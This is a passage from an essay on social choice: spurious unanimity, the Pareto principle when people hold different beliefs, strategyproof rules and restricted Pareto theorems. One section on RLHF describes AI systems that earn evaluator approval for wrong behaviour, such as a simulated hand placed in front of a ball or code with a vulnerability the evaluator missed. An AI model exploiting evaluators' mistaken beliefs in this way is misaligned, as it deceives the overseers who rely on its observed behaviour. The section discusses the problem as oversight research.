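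The argument depends heavily on the second claim, which many economists would reject. If what people want matters simply because they want it, unanimous agreement looks like an excellent reason to act. Mongin replies that preferring a book to exercise does not show that one should skip the exercise, or that society should spend more on libraries. He does not see why a preference should justify such conclusions just because everyone happens to share it.

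He suspects that the Pareto principle gets its appeal from two other principles. One is that a decision people make together is legitimate. But deciding is different from preferring, since voters may unanimously elect a candidate for strategic reasons even though some prefer a rival. The other is that society should choose an option that makes everyone better off. That also differs from preference, since a smoker may prefer to carry on even though stopping would be better for him. The duel plainly does not make both men better off.

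The impossibility theorems show that full Pareto conflicts with a coherent group preference, but not which of the two to give up. Mongin's argument does not assume that the observer maximises expected utility, so it offers a separate reason for giving up full Pareto.

### How to construct a spurious agreement

Mongin also gives a general recipe for such cases. Take an event $E$ and two outcomes, $c$ and $c'$. Act $a$ gives $c$ if $E$ happens and $c'$ if it does not, while act $b$ gives them the other way round. For a person who assigns $E$ probability $p$, the expected utility of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ by

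$$(2p-1)\,\bigl(u(c)-u(c')\bigr).$$

The first factor is positive if the person thinks $E$ more likely than not, and the second is positive if the person prefers $c$ to $c'$. Someone who expects $E$ and prefers $c$ therefore prefers $a$. So does someone who expects $E$ not to happen and prefers $c'$, because the product of two negative factors is positive. Dick and Jane both preferred $f$ for a similar reason.

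*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Some voters want to pass an amendment and others want to block it, and each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Both camps would support a two-thirds voting rule because each expects to win under it.

Mongin shows that any difference in beliefs is enough to produce such cases, as long as the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. One person need not think $E$ likely while the other thinks it unlikely, because Savage's axioms let one divide events as finely as one likes.

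Suppose Ann gives a coin a probability of 0.5 of landing heads and Bob gives it 0.7, so neither thinks heads unlikely. Now add a wheel that stops on red 80% of the time, and let $E$ be the event that the coin lands heads and the wheel stops on red. Ann gives $E$ a probability of 0.4, and Bob gives it 0.56. There is one banana to award, and whoever misses out gets a coconut. In one arrangement, Bob gets the banana if $E$ happens and Ann gets it otherwise. Both prefer this to the reverse, because Ann expects a 60% chance of getting the banana and Bob expects a 56% chance, even though there is only one banana. A group that weights them equally has no reason to favour either arrangement.

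In Savage's framework, two such people will have infinitely many spurious agreements. Mongin explains that, roughly speaking, an impossibility proof applies the Pareto principle to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one, and the proof fails if the principle does not cover the spurious one.

He suspected that other theories of choice under uncertainty would produce similar cases. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) supports this for people who hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In its example, two politicians hold the same set, yet their agreement still hides differences in both beliefs and tastes.

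### The bridge

In Mongin's own example, a poor country with old traditions of handicraft and farming borders a rich country that is modernising fast. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them if the people of the poor country agree. Some of them support the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they are eager for that to happen. The others want to keep their traditions. They support the bridge because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses, and expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient.

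Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation should not fund it on the basis of this agreement. The organisation would have to judge for itself how much traffic the bridge would carry and whether losing the old way of life would be good. It might still conclude that the bridge should be built, whereas the equally weighted group in the duel lost whatever happened.

In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2019) retell the bridge story with islanders and mainlanders who disagree about which way most of the traffic will flow. They also say that the duel is about whether the law should endorse a deal between private individuals, while the bridge is about whether a government should provide something that everyone has asked for. A decision-maker with several principals is usually closer to the government's position, because it has to choose a policy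 on their behalf, whereas the law can leave two people to make their own arrangements.

Mongin and Pivato report that the objection from spurious unanimity is now fairly well accepted, but they do not treat it as decisive. One of their two proposed rules keeps the full ex ante Pareto principle, so the objection applies to it. In return, the rule lets society's ranking of outcomes vary with the state of the world, which they count as an advantage to weigh against the defect.

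### Does the argument condemn ordinary trade?

People who trade also agree for different reasons. If an agreement gives no reason to act when the parties' reasons conflict, the case for markets would seem to be in doubt. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) addresses this worry with two mathematically identical trades.

In one trade, two people have an apple and a banana each. The first likes apples twice as much as bananas, and the second likes bananas twice as much as apples. They swap, so the first has two apples and the second has two bananas. In the other trade, two people have a dollar each and disagree about whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time. The first gives this a probability of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/3. They bet their dollars, so the first will have two dollars if the price is above $100 and the second will have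 two if it is not.

If an apple is worth 2/3 to the first person and a banana is worth 1/3, the swap raises that person's utility from 1 to 4/3. The bet also raises each person's expected holding from 1 dollar to 4/3 dollars. The fruit trade leaves both people with something they value more, whereas the expected holdings in the bet add up to 8/3 dollars when there are only two dollars.

Gilboa and colleagues explain the difference by noting that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken. If one person cares nothing for bananas and the other cares nothing for apples, an onlooker has no reason to question their swap. If one person is certain that oil will rise above $100 and the other is certain that it will not, one of them will turn out to be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues cite the game theorist Robert Aumann, who remarked that it makes sense to ask an expert about probabilities but not about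 what to like.

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, make the same point with a ring that its owner will sell for $100. If a buyer wants the ring because he finds it beautiful, the sale raises no difficulty. Another buyer offers $100 because he thinks the ring will let him see into the future. The owner thinks this is nonsense, and would not sell at that price if she believed it. Both of them want this second sale only because one of them is wrong about what the ring can do.

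Differences in belief do not make every trade suspect. In another of their examples, a computer scientist has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds. She puts the chance of success at 90% but will not risk her own money. An investor puts it at 30% but agrees to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit. He stands to gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so he would invest at any probability of success above about 18%. She risks nothing and gains if the company succeeds. Both would still want the deal if they swapped estimates, because its purpose is to move the risk to someone who can bear it.

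Not everyone accepts this asymmetry between beliefs and tastes. On one reading of Savage's theorem, probabilities and utilities are only numbers that summarise how a person chooses, and neither describes anything in the person's mind. There would then be no substantive difference between the fruit trade and the oil bet. Gilboa and colleagues grant that this view is coherent, but it fits poorly with how people treat beliefs and tastes. People present evidence to change each other's estimates, but they rarely argue that someone ought to like carrots more than broccoli. Gayer and colleagues add that new information changes a person's probabilities. Once the state is known, the probabilities no longer matter, while the utilities still measure how well things turned out.

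The asymmetry holds even if probabilities are not objective, as long as evidence bears on the question. No one can measure the chance of a war next year as they could measure the bias of a coin, but two people who disagree about it can still argue from the evidence.

A harder problem is that tastes often depend on beliefs. Someone may prefer apples to bananas because she thinks they are healthier, and Gayer and colleagues accept that such a disagreement is about facts. Preferences over most outcomes also depend partly on beliefs. "The old way of life disappears" sounds like a final result, but people who welcome or dread it are partly predicting what will come next. Mongin finds this a powerful criticism of economists who reject the Pareto principle for uncertain acts but keep it for outcomes. The line between beliefs and tastes depends on how finely the decision-maker describes the outcomes.

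Mongin himself does not rely on the asymmetry. In another version of his bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. A group he calls the cynics welcome the end of tradition but regret the comfort, because they fear that better-off people will demand more say in politics. The sentimentalists welcome the comfort and regret the end of tradition. Each group thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it regrets, so both support the bridge. Mongin argues that the observer is no more bound by this agreement than by the earlier one, because the two groups' reasons are still opposed.

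This is harder to accept. Suppose each group values the effect it likes at 3 and the effect it dislikes at −1. The bridge is then worth 2 to both groups, so any positively weighted sum of their utilities is higher with the bridge than without it. Nobody is mistaken, and the observer can approve the bridge without deciding whose values are right. If Mongin is correct here, the Pareto principle fails even in Harsanyi's setting, where it causes no contradiction.

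His position would also cast doubt on many political compromises. Metschl recalls an example from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which a Catholic and a communist both prefer a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion to having no plan. They want different things from the plan, but each gets something worth having.

Even so, Mongin's argument need not count against the fruit trade. One person wants the swap because she gets apples, and the other because he gets bananas. These reasons concern different people's meals and do not contradict each other. The cynics and sentimentalists, by contrast, make opposite judgements about the same two effects on their country.

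### Individual sovereignty

Another defence of the Pareto principle appeals to people's right to run their own lives. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, formalises this as the rule that if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. Mori calls a society that breaks this rule paternalistic. For example, a car passenger and society may agree that serious injuries are bad, but society may be more cautious about the risk and make the passenger wear a seatbelt.

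If people care only about what happens to themselves, sovereignty leads to full Pareto. Suppose everyone prefers one act to another. Society could move from the less preferred act to the preferred one by changing one person's prospects at a time, with that person's approval. Respecting each person's choices about their own affairs would then mean respecting every preference they all share, including preferences for bets.

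But no group with a single set of beliefs can defer to everyone in this way, as Ann's and Bob's bets on the coin showed. When Mori extends sovereignty to people with different beliefs, he limits it to acts whose probabilities they agree on. This limited sovereignty does not support the duel.

Sovereignty can also conflict with a unanimous preference when people care about each other. Suppose two brothers enjoy riding motorbikes, but each worries when the other rides. Riding adds 1 to a brother's own utility, and his brother's riding subtracts 2. If both ride, each ends up at −1, so both would prefer that neither rode. But a society that respects sovereignty must let each brother decide about his own riding, so it ranks both riding above neither riding. Under Mori's theorem, such a society gives weight only to what people want for themselves. Their concern for others can affect only how much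 weight each person gets.

People may still not want anyone to overrule them. Metschl points out that they might insist on their shared choice even when they know that it rests on very different beliefs and values. It is not obvious that a planner may ignore them. Principals who can withhold consent have an especially strong bargaining position, since each can refuse any arrangement that looks worse by their own estimate.

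### Self-interest and responsibility

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, suggests that how strong a reason to act unanimity gives depends on whose interests are at stake. He considers two people who would share the profits of an investment equally. The investment returns ten times its cost if two independent conditions both hold, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance that both hold is above 10%.

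| | First condition holds | Second condition holds | Both hold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 10% | 9% | Do not invest |
| Second person | 10% | 90% | 9% | Do not invest |
| Group | 50% | 50% | 25% | Invest |

The two people have the same tastes and both put the probability of success at 9%, but they are pessimistic about different conditions. If the group merges their estimates for each condition and multiplies the results, it gets 25% and decides to invest, though neither person wants to. Averaging their estimates of overall success would give 9% and avoid the conflict. The argument for 25% is that it uses the group's view of each condition, and therefore reflects the group's reasons.

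Nehring assumes that each person already knows the other's estimates, so they have nothing left to learn from each other. If the money is their own, he thinks the group should respect their refusal. Telling them that the right figure is 25% means telling both that they should believe something they do not. He offers two defences against this paternalism. The pluralist defence is that reasonable people can disagree about the same evidence, so their disagreement does not prove that anyone is mistaken. The liberal defence is that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

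Suppose the two are trustees investing money that a child will inherit. Neither has a personal stake, and their preferences count only as information about what would be best for the child. The liberal defence fails because trustees are not free to make mistakes with someone else's money. Nehring argues that the pluralist defence fails too. The 25% is now the group's summary of the evidence, and adopting it does not imply that either trustee should change their mind.

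Both trustees do put the chance of success at 9%, but Nehring argues that this figure adds no information. All their evidence is about the two separate conditions, and each trustee got 9% by multiplying their estimates for those conditions. The result is so low because each trustee happens to doubt the condition that the other is confident about, and Nehring sees no reason why this pattern should affect the group's decision.

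His clearest example of shared responsibility is a court case. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages, which requires that he had a duty of care, that he was negligent and that his negligence caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two. All three would therefore refuse damages, but a panel that votes on each point separately will accept each one by two votes to one and award damages.

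Nehring concedes that his view has a paradoxical consequence. The responsible choice is not to invest if either trustee is solely in charge, but to invest if they are jointly in charge, even though nobody has learned anything new. He thinks this must be because a group that shares a responsibility is an agent distinct from its members. The paradox depends on how the group merges its members' estimates. If it uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two estimates), it gets 30% for each condition and 9% for both, so it would not invest. But Nehring proves that for some more complicated decisions the conflict can arise under any rule that treats everyone alike and merges the estimates for each condition separately.

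The implications of his distinction for the duel are less clear. The gentlemen are risking their own lives, so the liberal defence seems to apply to them. But no single estimate of who will win could justify the duel to both men, whereas a single estimate of 9% justifies refusal for both investors.

The distinction matters for anyone who acts for several principals, because principals are often trustees themselves. Gayer and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. Two retirement funds could bet against each other on the price of oil, each expecting to profit, but one fund's pensioners would pay for the other fund's gains.

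## Finding out what each principal believes and wants

The duel looks like a bad idea because each man puts his own chance of winning at 85%. An observer who knew only that both wanted to fight could not tell whether they were overconfident or cared more about honour than about survival. To tell genuine from spurious agreement, a decision-maker needs to know each principal's beliefs and tastes separately, but usually sees only which options the principals prefer. Mongin remarks that welfare economists who apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes rarely mention how much they need to know. Applying the full principle requires knowing only people's preferences.

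### Same bets, different beliefs

Suppose Ann lives by a river and puts the probability of a flood at 0.25. A dollar is worth twice as much to her in a flood, because she would have repairs to pay for. A contract costs $40 and pays $100 if there is a flood, so it leaves her $60 better off in a flood and $40 worse off otherwise. Its value to her is 0.25 × 2 × 60 − 0.75 × 40 = 0. Its value to someone who puts the probability at 0.4 and values a dollar equally in both cases is 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 0. Both are indifferent at $40 and would buy at any lower price. They also agree about every other bet on the flood, because each bet's value to Ann is 1.25 times its value to the other person.

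Ann's utility for money is state-dependent, since a flood changes it. If $v_s$ is her utility function in state $s$, her expected utility from an act $f$ is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,v_s(f(s)).$$

Ann's choices depend only on the products of $p(s)$ and $v_s$. If we replace $p(s)$ with another probability $q(s)$ and multiply $v_s$ by $p(s)/q(s)$, the score of every act stays the same. So any flood probability between 0 and 1 fits all her choices, given a suitable utility function.

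Savage's method assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state, so it would assign both people a probability of 0.4. Ann satisfies his axioms because she ranks sums of money in the same order whether or not there is a flood, so we cannot tell from her choices that the assumption is wrong.

This ambiguity affects which agreements count as spurious. Suppose Bob also puts the probability of a flood at 0.25, values a dollar equally in both cases, and offers Ann the contract for $32. Ann expects to gain 0.25 × 2 × 68 − 0.75 × 32 = 10, and Bob expects to gain 0.75 × 32 − 0.25 × 68 = 7. They agree on the probability of a flood, and the contract moves money to the person who will need it more, so it is ordinary insurance. But if Ann instead puts the probability at 0.4 and values a dollar equally in both cases, the same contract is a bet like the one on the price of oil.

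Whether money is worth more to Ann in a flood also affects what a decision-maker should do for her. Suppose the decision-maker settles on a flood probability of 0.25 and combines it with her tastes. If money is worth double to her in a flood, the $32 contract is worth 0.25 × 2 × 68 − 0.75 × 32 = 10. If money is worth the same to her either way, the contract is worth 0.25 × 68 − 0.75 × 32 = −7.

### Ways to separate the two

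Economists and computer scientists both try to infer what people want from long series of choices, but the choices alone don't supply enough information. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The unknowns in a standard model are the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and a discount factor for future rewards. By Rawat and Rust's count, a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknowns, while a complete record of how often the person takes each action in each state supplies only 20 numbers, so researchers have to fill the gap with assumptions.

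A common assumption is "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. It can't hold for all the principals when they disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong. Another approach is to treat the rewards as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred professional tennis servers' beliefs about where to aim by assuming that winning a game was worth 1 and losing it 0. This works when the players' goals are known, but a decision-maker with several principals rarely knows what each of them wants.

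Researchers can also assume a value for one action in each state. A reader who gives up on a serialised novel, for example, presumably gets nothing more from it. If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly but still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

One can also observe the same person in two environments. Rawat and Rust report a proof that this reveals rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. If Ann moved to a valley where she accepted an official flood probability of 50%, her bets there would show that a dollar was worth twice as much to her in a flood. If her tastes had not changed with the move, her bets at home would then reveal the probability she assigned to a flood there.

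*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) replaces the move with a thought experiment in which the person ranks acts as if the states had given probabilities. If Ann supposed that a flood was as likely as not, she would find $100 in a flood as good as $200 without one, so she values a dollar twice as much in a flood. In her actual bets, she treats a dollar in a flood as worth two-thirds of a dollar without one. Dividing two-thirds by two gives her odds of a flood as one to three, which is a probability of 0.25.

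The method needs an axiom that links the two rankings: Ann's preferences within a given state must not change when she supposes that the state has a different probability. If both rankings also satisfy the usual axioms for lotteries, they determine her state-dependent utilities and the relative probabilities of all the states that matter to her.

The thought experiment is the method's weak point. Mongin doubts that people can make sense of preferences based on a probability they do not hold. The economist Jacques Drèze objected that the method relies on what people say, which he considered unreliable, rather than on what they do. The result can also depend on which probability the questioner picks. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that this choice is arbitrary and that the method therefore does not guarantee a unique belief. If Ann's answers under a supposed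 10% chance of flooding implied that a dollar was worth three times as much in a flood, the same calculation would put her probability at 2/11, or about 18%.

An alternative system by Karni and Schmeidler does give a unique answer. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) explains that this system adds a ranking of lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an outcome, such as "a flood, with $200 in hand". Ann's answers are still hypothetical, because nobody can make a flood depend on a coin toss.

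### Does state-dependent utility remove the impossibility?

State-dependent utility might also seem to offer a way around the impossibility theorem. Mongin calls the conflict between full Pareto and a coherent group preference the "paradox of the Bayesian experts", and shows that it disappears if everyone, including the group, may have any state-dependent utility. The group adds up its members' expected utilities with positive weights, which satisfies every version of the Pareto principle. Its utility in each state is then the weighted sum of the members' utilities in that state, each multiplied by that member's probability for the state.

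Mongin thinks this is a poor solution because, if utility can vary between states without restriction, nobody's choices reveal a probability, and the theory no longer attributes definite beliefs to anyone. He therefore repeats the analysis, using the method of supposed probabilities to determine beliefs and applying the Pareto principle to both actual and hypothetical preferences. He finds that the impossibility returns, but only for some states.

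He illustrates the difference with two holidaymakers. In good weather, the adventurous one prefers rock climbing to canoeing and does not mind whether they picnic or swim. The quiet one cares whether they picnic or swim, but not whether they climb or canoe. In bad weather, neither has any preference. Suppose they disagree about how likely excellent weather is relative to fair weather. Their tastes are independent in both kinds of good weather, so under weak Pareto the group has to adopt one person's relative probabilities for the two, and under strict Pareto there is no solution. The theorem does not restrict the probability of bad weather in this way, because their tastes do not differ there.

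The paradox is easier to escape with three or more people. Mongin gives a three-person example in which the group copies nobody's beliefs or tastes, because the three people's utilities are not independent in any state. He concludes that state-dependent utility weakens the paradox without resolving it.

The unrestricted solution also has a drawback. If the group gives Dick's and Jane's scores equal weight, each person's tastes count in proportion to the probability that person gave to the state that occurs.

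| | Dick's probability | Jane's probability | Jane's weight relative to Dick's | Group's value for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E happens | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.325 |
| E does not happen | 0.9 | 0.7 | 7/9 | 0.231 |

Jane's preferences get three times the weight of Dick's if E happens, and seven-ninths the weight if it doesn't. Suppose the group learns whether E happened and then must choose between the prize r and a 30% chance of the best prize. Jane values r at 0.4, so she prefers r, while Dick values it at 0.1, so he prefers the 30% chance. The group chooses r if E happened and the 30% chance if it didn't.

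Neither person's tastes depend on E, and E has no bearing on how good r is. If E happens, Dick doesn't get his way on r because he thought E unlikely. By his own estimate this was a good arrangement, since he gets the larger say in the state he considers 90% likely, but he may see it differently after E. As observations come in, a policy that runs over time can shift priority between people in the same way.

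### Reasons to misreport

Principals who know how a group will use their answers may also have a reason to lie. Suppose two partners have identical tastes. They can invest in a project that is worth 10 if event E happens and nothing otherwise, or take a sure 4. The first partner gives E a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.3. The group averages these to get 0.45, so it values the project at 4.5 and invests.

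The second partner values the project at only 3. If he reports 0.1 instead of 0.3, the average falls to 0.35, the group values the project at 3.5, and he gets the sure 4 he wanted. The first partner can reverse this by reporting 0.8. If both exaggerate as much as they can, they report 1 and 0, and the average of 0.5 contains no information about how likely either of them thinks E is.

In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) work out which rules avoid this problem. In their model, everyone reports their beliefs and utilities, and a rule selects an act. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. They also require the rule to select an act whenever everyone finds it best.

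When there are at least three outcomes and every act is available, any such rule must give some person their favourite outcome in every state. It can use three methods to decide whose favourite it will be:

- *Constant*: the rule assigns the state to a particular person in advance.
- *Bilaterally dictatorial*: one person chooses the event they think most likely from a fixed menu and gets their favourite outcome if it happens. A second person gets theirs otherwise.
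- *Bilaterally consensual*: the rule provisionally gives one event to one person and the remaining states to another. They swap if each reports that the other's event is more likely.

A rule may divide the states into blocks and use a different method, and a different pair of people, for each block.

Suppose the two partners now face a decision in which they have different favourites. The second partner starts with control if E happens, and the first has control if it does not. Each thinks the other's event is more likely, so they swap. The first partner's chance of getting his favourite rises from 0.4 to 0.6 by his own estimate, and the second partner's rises from 0.3 to 0.7 by his. Neither can gain by lying, because a false report could only leave him with the event he considers less likely.

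This swap has the same structure as Mongin's recipe for a spurious agreement. If the partners' tastes are opposed, both welcome the swap only because they disagree about E. A strategyproof rule of this kind can use people's beliefs to give each person control where that person expects it to matter, but it never merges those beliefs into a shared estimate.

The rules also exclude compromises. *Strategyproof Choice of Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which one person values outcomes a, b and c at 1, 0.99 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.99 and 1. Outcome b is the obvious choice, but a strategyproof rule can never select it here. If a rule selected b whenever both people liked it enough, each could pretend to dislike it in the hope of getting their favourite. If each person instead controlled an event that both considered 50% likely,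 each would expect a value of only 0.5. None of the rules treats everybody alike, and unless one person controls every state, none always selects an act that is Pareto efficient by people's own estimates.

These limits do not apply to some simpler decisions. For example, when an odd number of people choose between two fixed acts by majority vote, nobody gains by voting against their own preference. But the votes show only which act each person prefers, not whether the majority agree for the same reasons.

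Another approach is to pay people for accuracy. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they reported for an event E and whether E happened. One version pays $k(1-(1-r)^2)$ if E happens and $k(1-r^2)$ if it does not, where $r$ is the reported probability and $k$ sets the size of the payment. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ but reports $r$ expects to earn $k(p-r)^2$ less than if they had reported $p$, so they maximize their expected payment by reporting honestly.

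That holds only if the forecaster has no stake in the decision. The second partner gains 1 if he stops the project, and he can stop it by reporting slightly less than 0.2. He loses about $k(0.3-0.2)^2$, or $0.01k$, by lying. Deterring him would require a $k$ of at least 100, ten times what the project is worth if it succeeds.

Scoring rules do not solve the flood problem either. Ann believes the probability of a flood is 0.25, but she would report 0.4 because she cares more about the payment she would receive in a flood. Bahel and Sprumont also note that these methods elicit only beliefs. The methods do not show how people value outcomes or which act a group should choose.

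### When evaluators are mistaken about what an AI did

Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a system's behaviour and developers train the system to earn better judgements. Each judgement depends on what the person wants and what they believe the system did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, which rewarded the wrong behaviour.

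Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model what the evaluator believed. If the developers know that an evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit the approval to grasping. In Lang and Forré's theory, people value behaviour by its features. An evaluator's rating of an observation $o$ is

$$G(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega,$$

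where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes feature $\omega$ is present and $R_\omega$ is how much the evaluator likes it. If the developers know the ratings and the beliefs, they can try to solve for the values. Lang and Forré give the example of a child called Alice, who rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
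|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Story 4 has the features of two copies of story 2 plus one extra unit of non-linear storytelling, which is therefore worth 4 − 2 = 2. Story 2 then implies that moral lessons are worth −1, and the other two stories imply that scariness is worth 1 and rule-breaking −2.

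The calculation can fail if the evaluator overlooks something. In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and does not notice that one has a security vulnerability. The ratings would be the same whether the evaluator hated vulnerabilities or loved them, so a system could learn to write vulnerable code. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves the problem, even if the evaluator still misses the first one. In general, the ratings determine a behaviour's value if its true features are a weighted combination of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the examples.

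All this requires the developers to know what the evaluator noticed. Suppose one evaluator hates vulnerabilities but misses this one, while a second sees it and does not care. They may give the code the same rating, and someone who had only the ratings would not see that their values conflict.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and the ratings still leave no ambiguity under it. They suggest building one from a large general-purpose AI model, perhaps by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator. The AI model would have to miss whatever the evaluator misses. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, which they have not tested.

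Evaluators can also misjudge what a system can do. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer that it take a long detour around a ledge it could safely cross. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about a system's abilities influenced their preferences. It also concludes from a theoretical analysis that feedback leads to the best policy when evaluators judge those abilities accurately.

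People's beliefs may also change while a system is learning from them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring values from uncertain or error-prone people assumed that their behaviour followed a fixed pattern, and studies people who are still learning. Errors in the inferred values matter more over long periods. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves an upper limit on how far a given error in the learned rewards can distort the estimated value of a policy. The limit is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each period's reward relative to the previous period's, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit ten times larger.

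## Limiting the Pareto principle to agreed probabilities

Spurious agreements like the duel depend on conflicting beliefs, so in 2004 Gilboa and colleagues proposed applying the Pareto principle only where beliefs do not conflict. Their restricted Pareto rule covers bets on a roulette wheel that everyone trusts, but not the duel, because the two men disagree about who will win. A group that follows the rule can have a single set of beliefs and tastes without simply adopting those of one member. The rule also constrains what the group may believe about events on which its members disagree, even though it never applies to bets on those events.

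### The rule and the theorem

An event is agreed if every principal gives it the same probability. Gilboa and colleagues call an act a lottery if, for every set of outcomes, the event that the act produces one of them is agreed. The principals then agree on how likely the act is to lead to each outcome, although they may value the outcomes differently. Under the restricted Pareto rule, if every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too.

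Dick thinks act f has an 8% chance of yielding the prize r, and Jane thinks the chance is 24%, so f is not a lottery in this sense. The group therefore does not have to share their preference for f over g, and the average person can prefer g.

The theorem assumes that the principals and the group all maximise subjective expected utility, and that each of them prefers some outcome to another. It also needs a rich set of states, in which one can always divide an event into less likely parts. Under these assumptions, the group satisfies the restricted rule exactly when its probability $p_0$ and utility $u_0$ have the form

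$$p_0 = \sum_i v_i\,p_i, \qquad u_0 = \sum_i w_i\,u_i,$$

where the belief weights $v_i$ add up to one. A constant added to $u_0$ would not affect any choice.

One direction is easy to check. If every principal gives an event a probability of 0.3, any combination of their probabilities whose weights add up to one also gives it 0.3. The group therefore assigns the same probabilities in every lottery as its members do. If the members are all indifferent between two lotteries, the weighted sum of their utilities is the same for both, so the group is indifferent too.

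### How the proof works

The other direction starts with events that everyone considers 50% likely. Suppose the group gives such an event a probability of 0.55 and prefers one of two prizes. One act gives the preferred prize if the event happens and the other prize if it does not, and a second act swaps them. Each principal thinks both acts give an even chance of either prize, so each is indifferent between the acts, whatever their tastes. But the group prefers the first act, which breaks the rule. So the group must also give the event a probability of 0.5.

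The next step concerns two events, F and G, whose probabilities people dispute. Ann gives each a probability of 0.5, and Bob gives each 0.7. Suppose a wheel stops on red half the time and black half the time, and everyone regards it as independent of F and G. Ann gives the combined event "red and F, or black and not G" a probability of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and Bob gives it 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. By the first step, the group must also give it 0.5, which is possible only if the group considers F and G equally likely. If the group gave F 0.6 and G 0.65, for example, the combined event would get 0.475.

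The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the list of probabilities that the principals give it. The wheel can also combine any two events half and half. Each principal, like the group, then gives the combination the average of the probabilities they give the two events. A rule that turns lists into single numbers and preserves all such averages must be a linear combination. Its weights must add up to one, because the principals and the group all give the whole set of states a probability of one.

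Gilboa and colleagues do not need an actual wheel, because a theorem by Lyapunov provides events with agreed probabilities. When the states are rich enough, one can choose any list of probabilities and divide the states into events to which the principals and the group all assign those probabilities. Every lottery in Harsanyi's framework therefore corresponds to some act whose probabilities everyone accepts, so Harsanyi's theorem implies that the group's utility is a linear combination of the principals' utilities.

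### Why the rule affects disputed events

People can agree on the probability of an event while disagreeing about the events that make it up. Suppose Ann thinks the probability that a coin landed heads is 0.5 and the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.2, while Bob thinks they are 0.7 and 0.6. A wheel stops on red two times in three and on black otherwise. They win a prize if it stops on red and the coin landed heads, or if it stops on black and there is no rain tomorrow. Ann puts the chance of winning at 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.6. Bob gets 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.4, which is also 0.6, because his higher probability of heads offsets his lower probability of no rain.

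Both are therefore indifferent between this bet and a simple 60% chance of the same prize, and the group must be too. If the group gives heads a probability of 0.6, it has to give rain a probability of 0.4. If it gave rain a probability of 0.5 instead, it would put the chance of winning at about 57% and would prefer the simple 60% chance.

The rule does not cover bets on heads alone or rain alone, because Ann and Bob disagree about both probabilities. But if the group sets its probability of heads halfway between theirs, it must do the same for rain. With two principals who disagree, the group's choice of one disputed probability fixes all the others. Even if Ann is a meteorologist and Bob saw the coin land, the group cannot use her probability for rain and his for heads.

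If people with identical tastes are all indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too, even when they dispute the probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues point out that this also follows from their theorem, so it needs no separate condition.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not require the weights to be positive. With a weight of −0.5 for Ann and 1.5 for Bob, a group could give heads a probability of 0.8 even though neither of them thinks heads is that likely. Weights this extreme sometimes give other events negative probabilities, which rules them out, but the restricted rule alone does not guarantee that the group's probabilities lie between those of its members.

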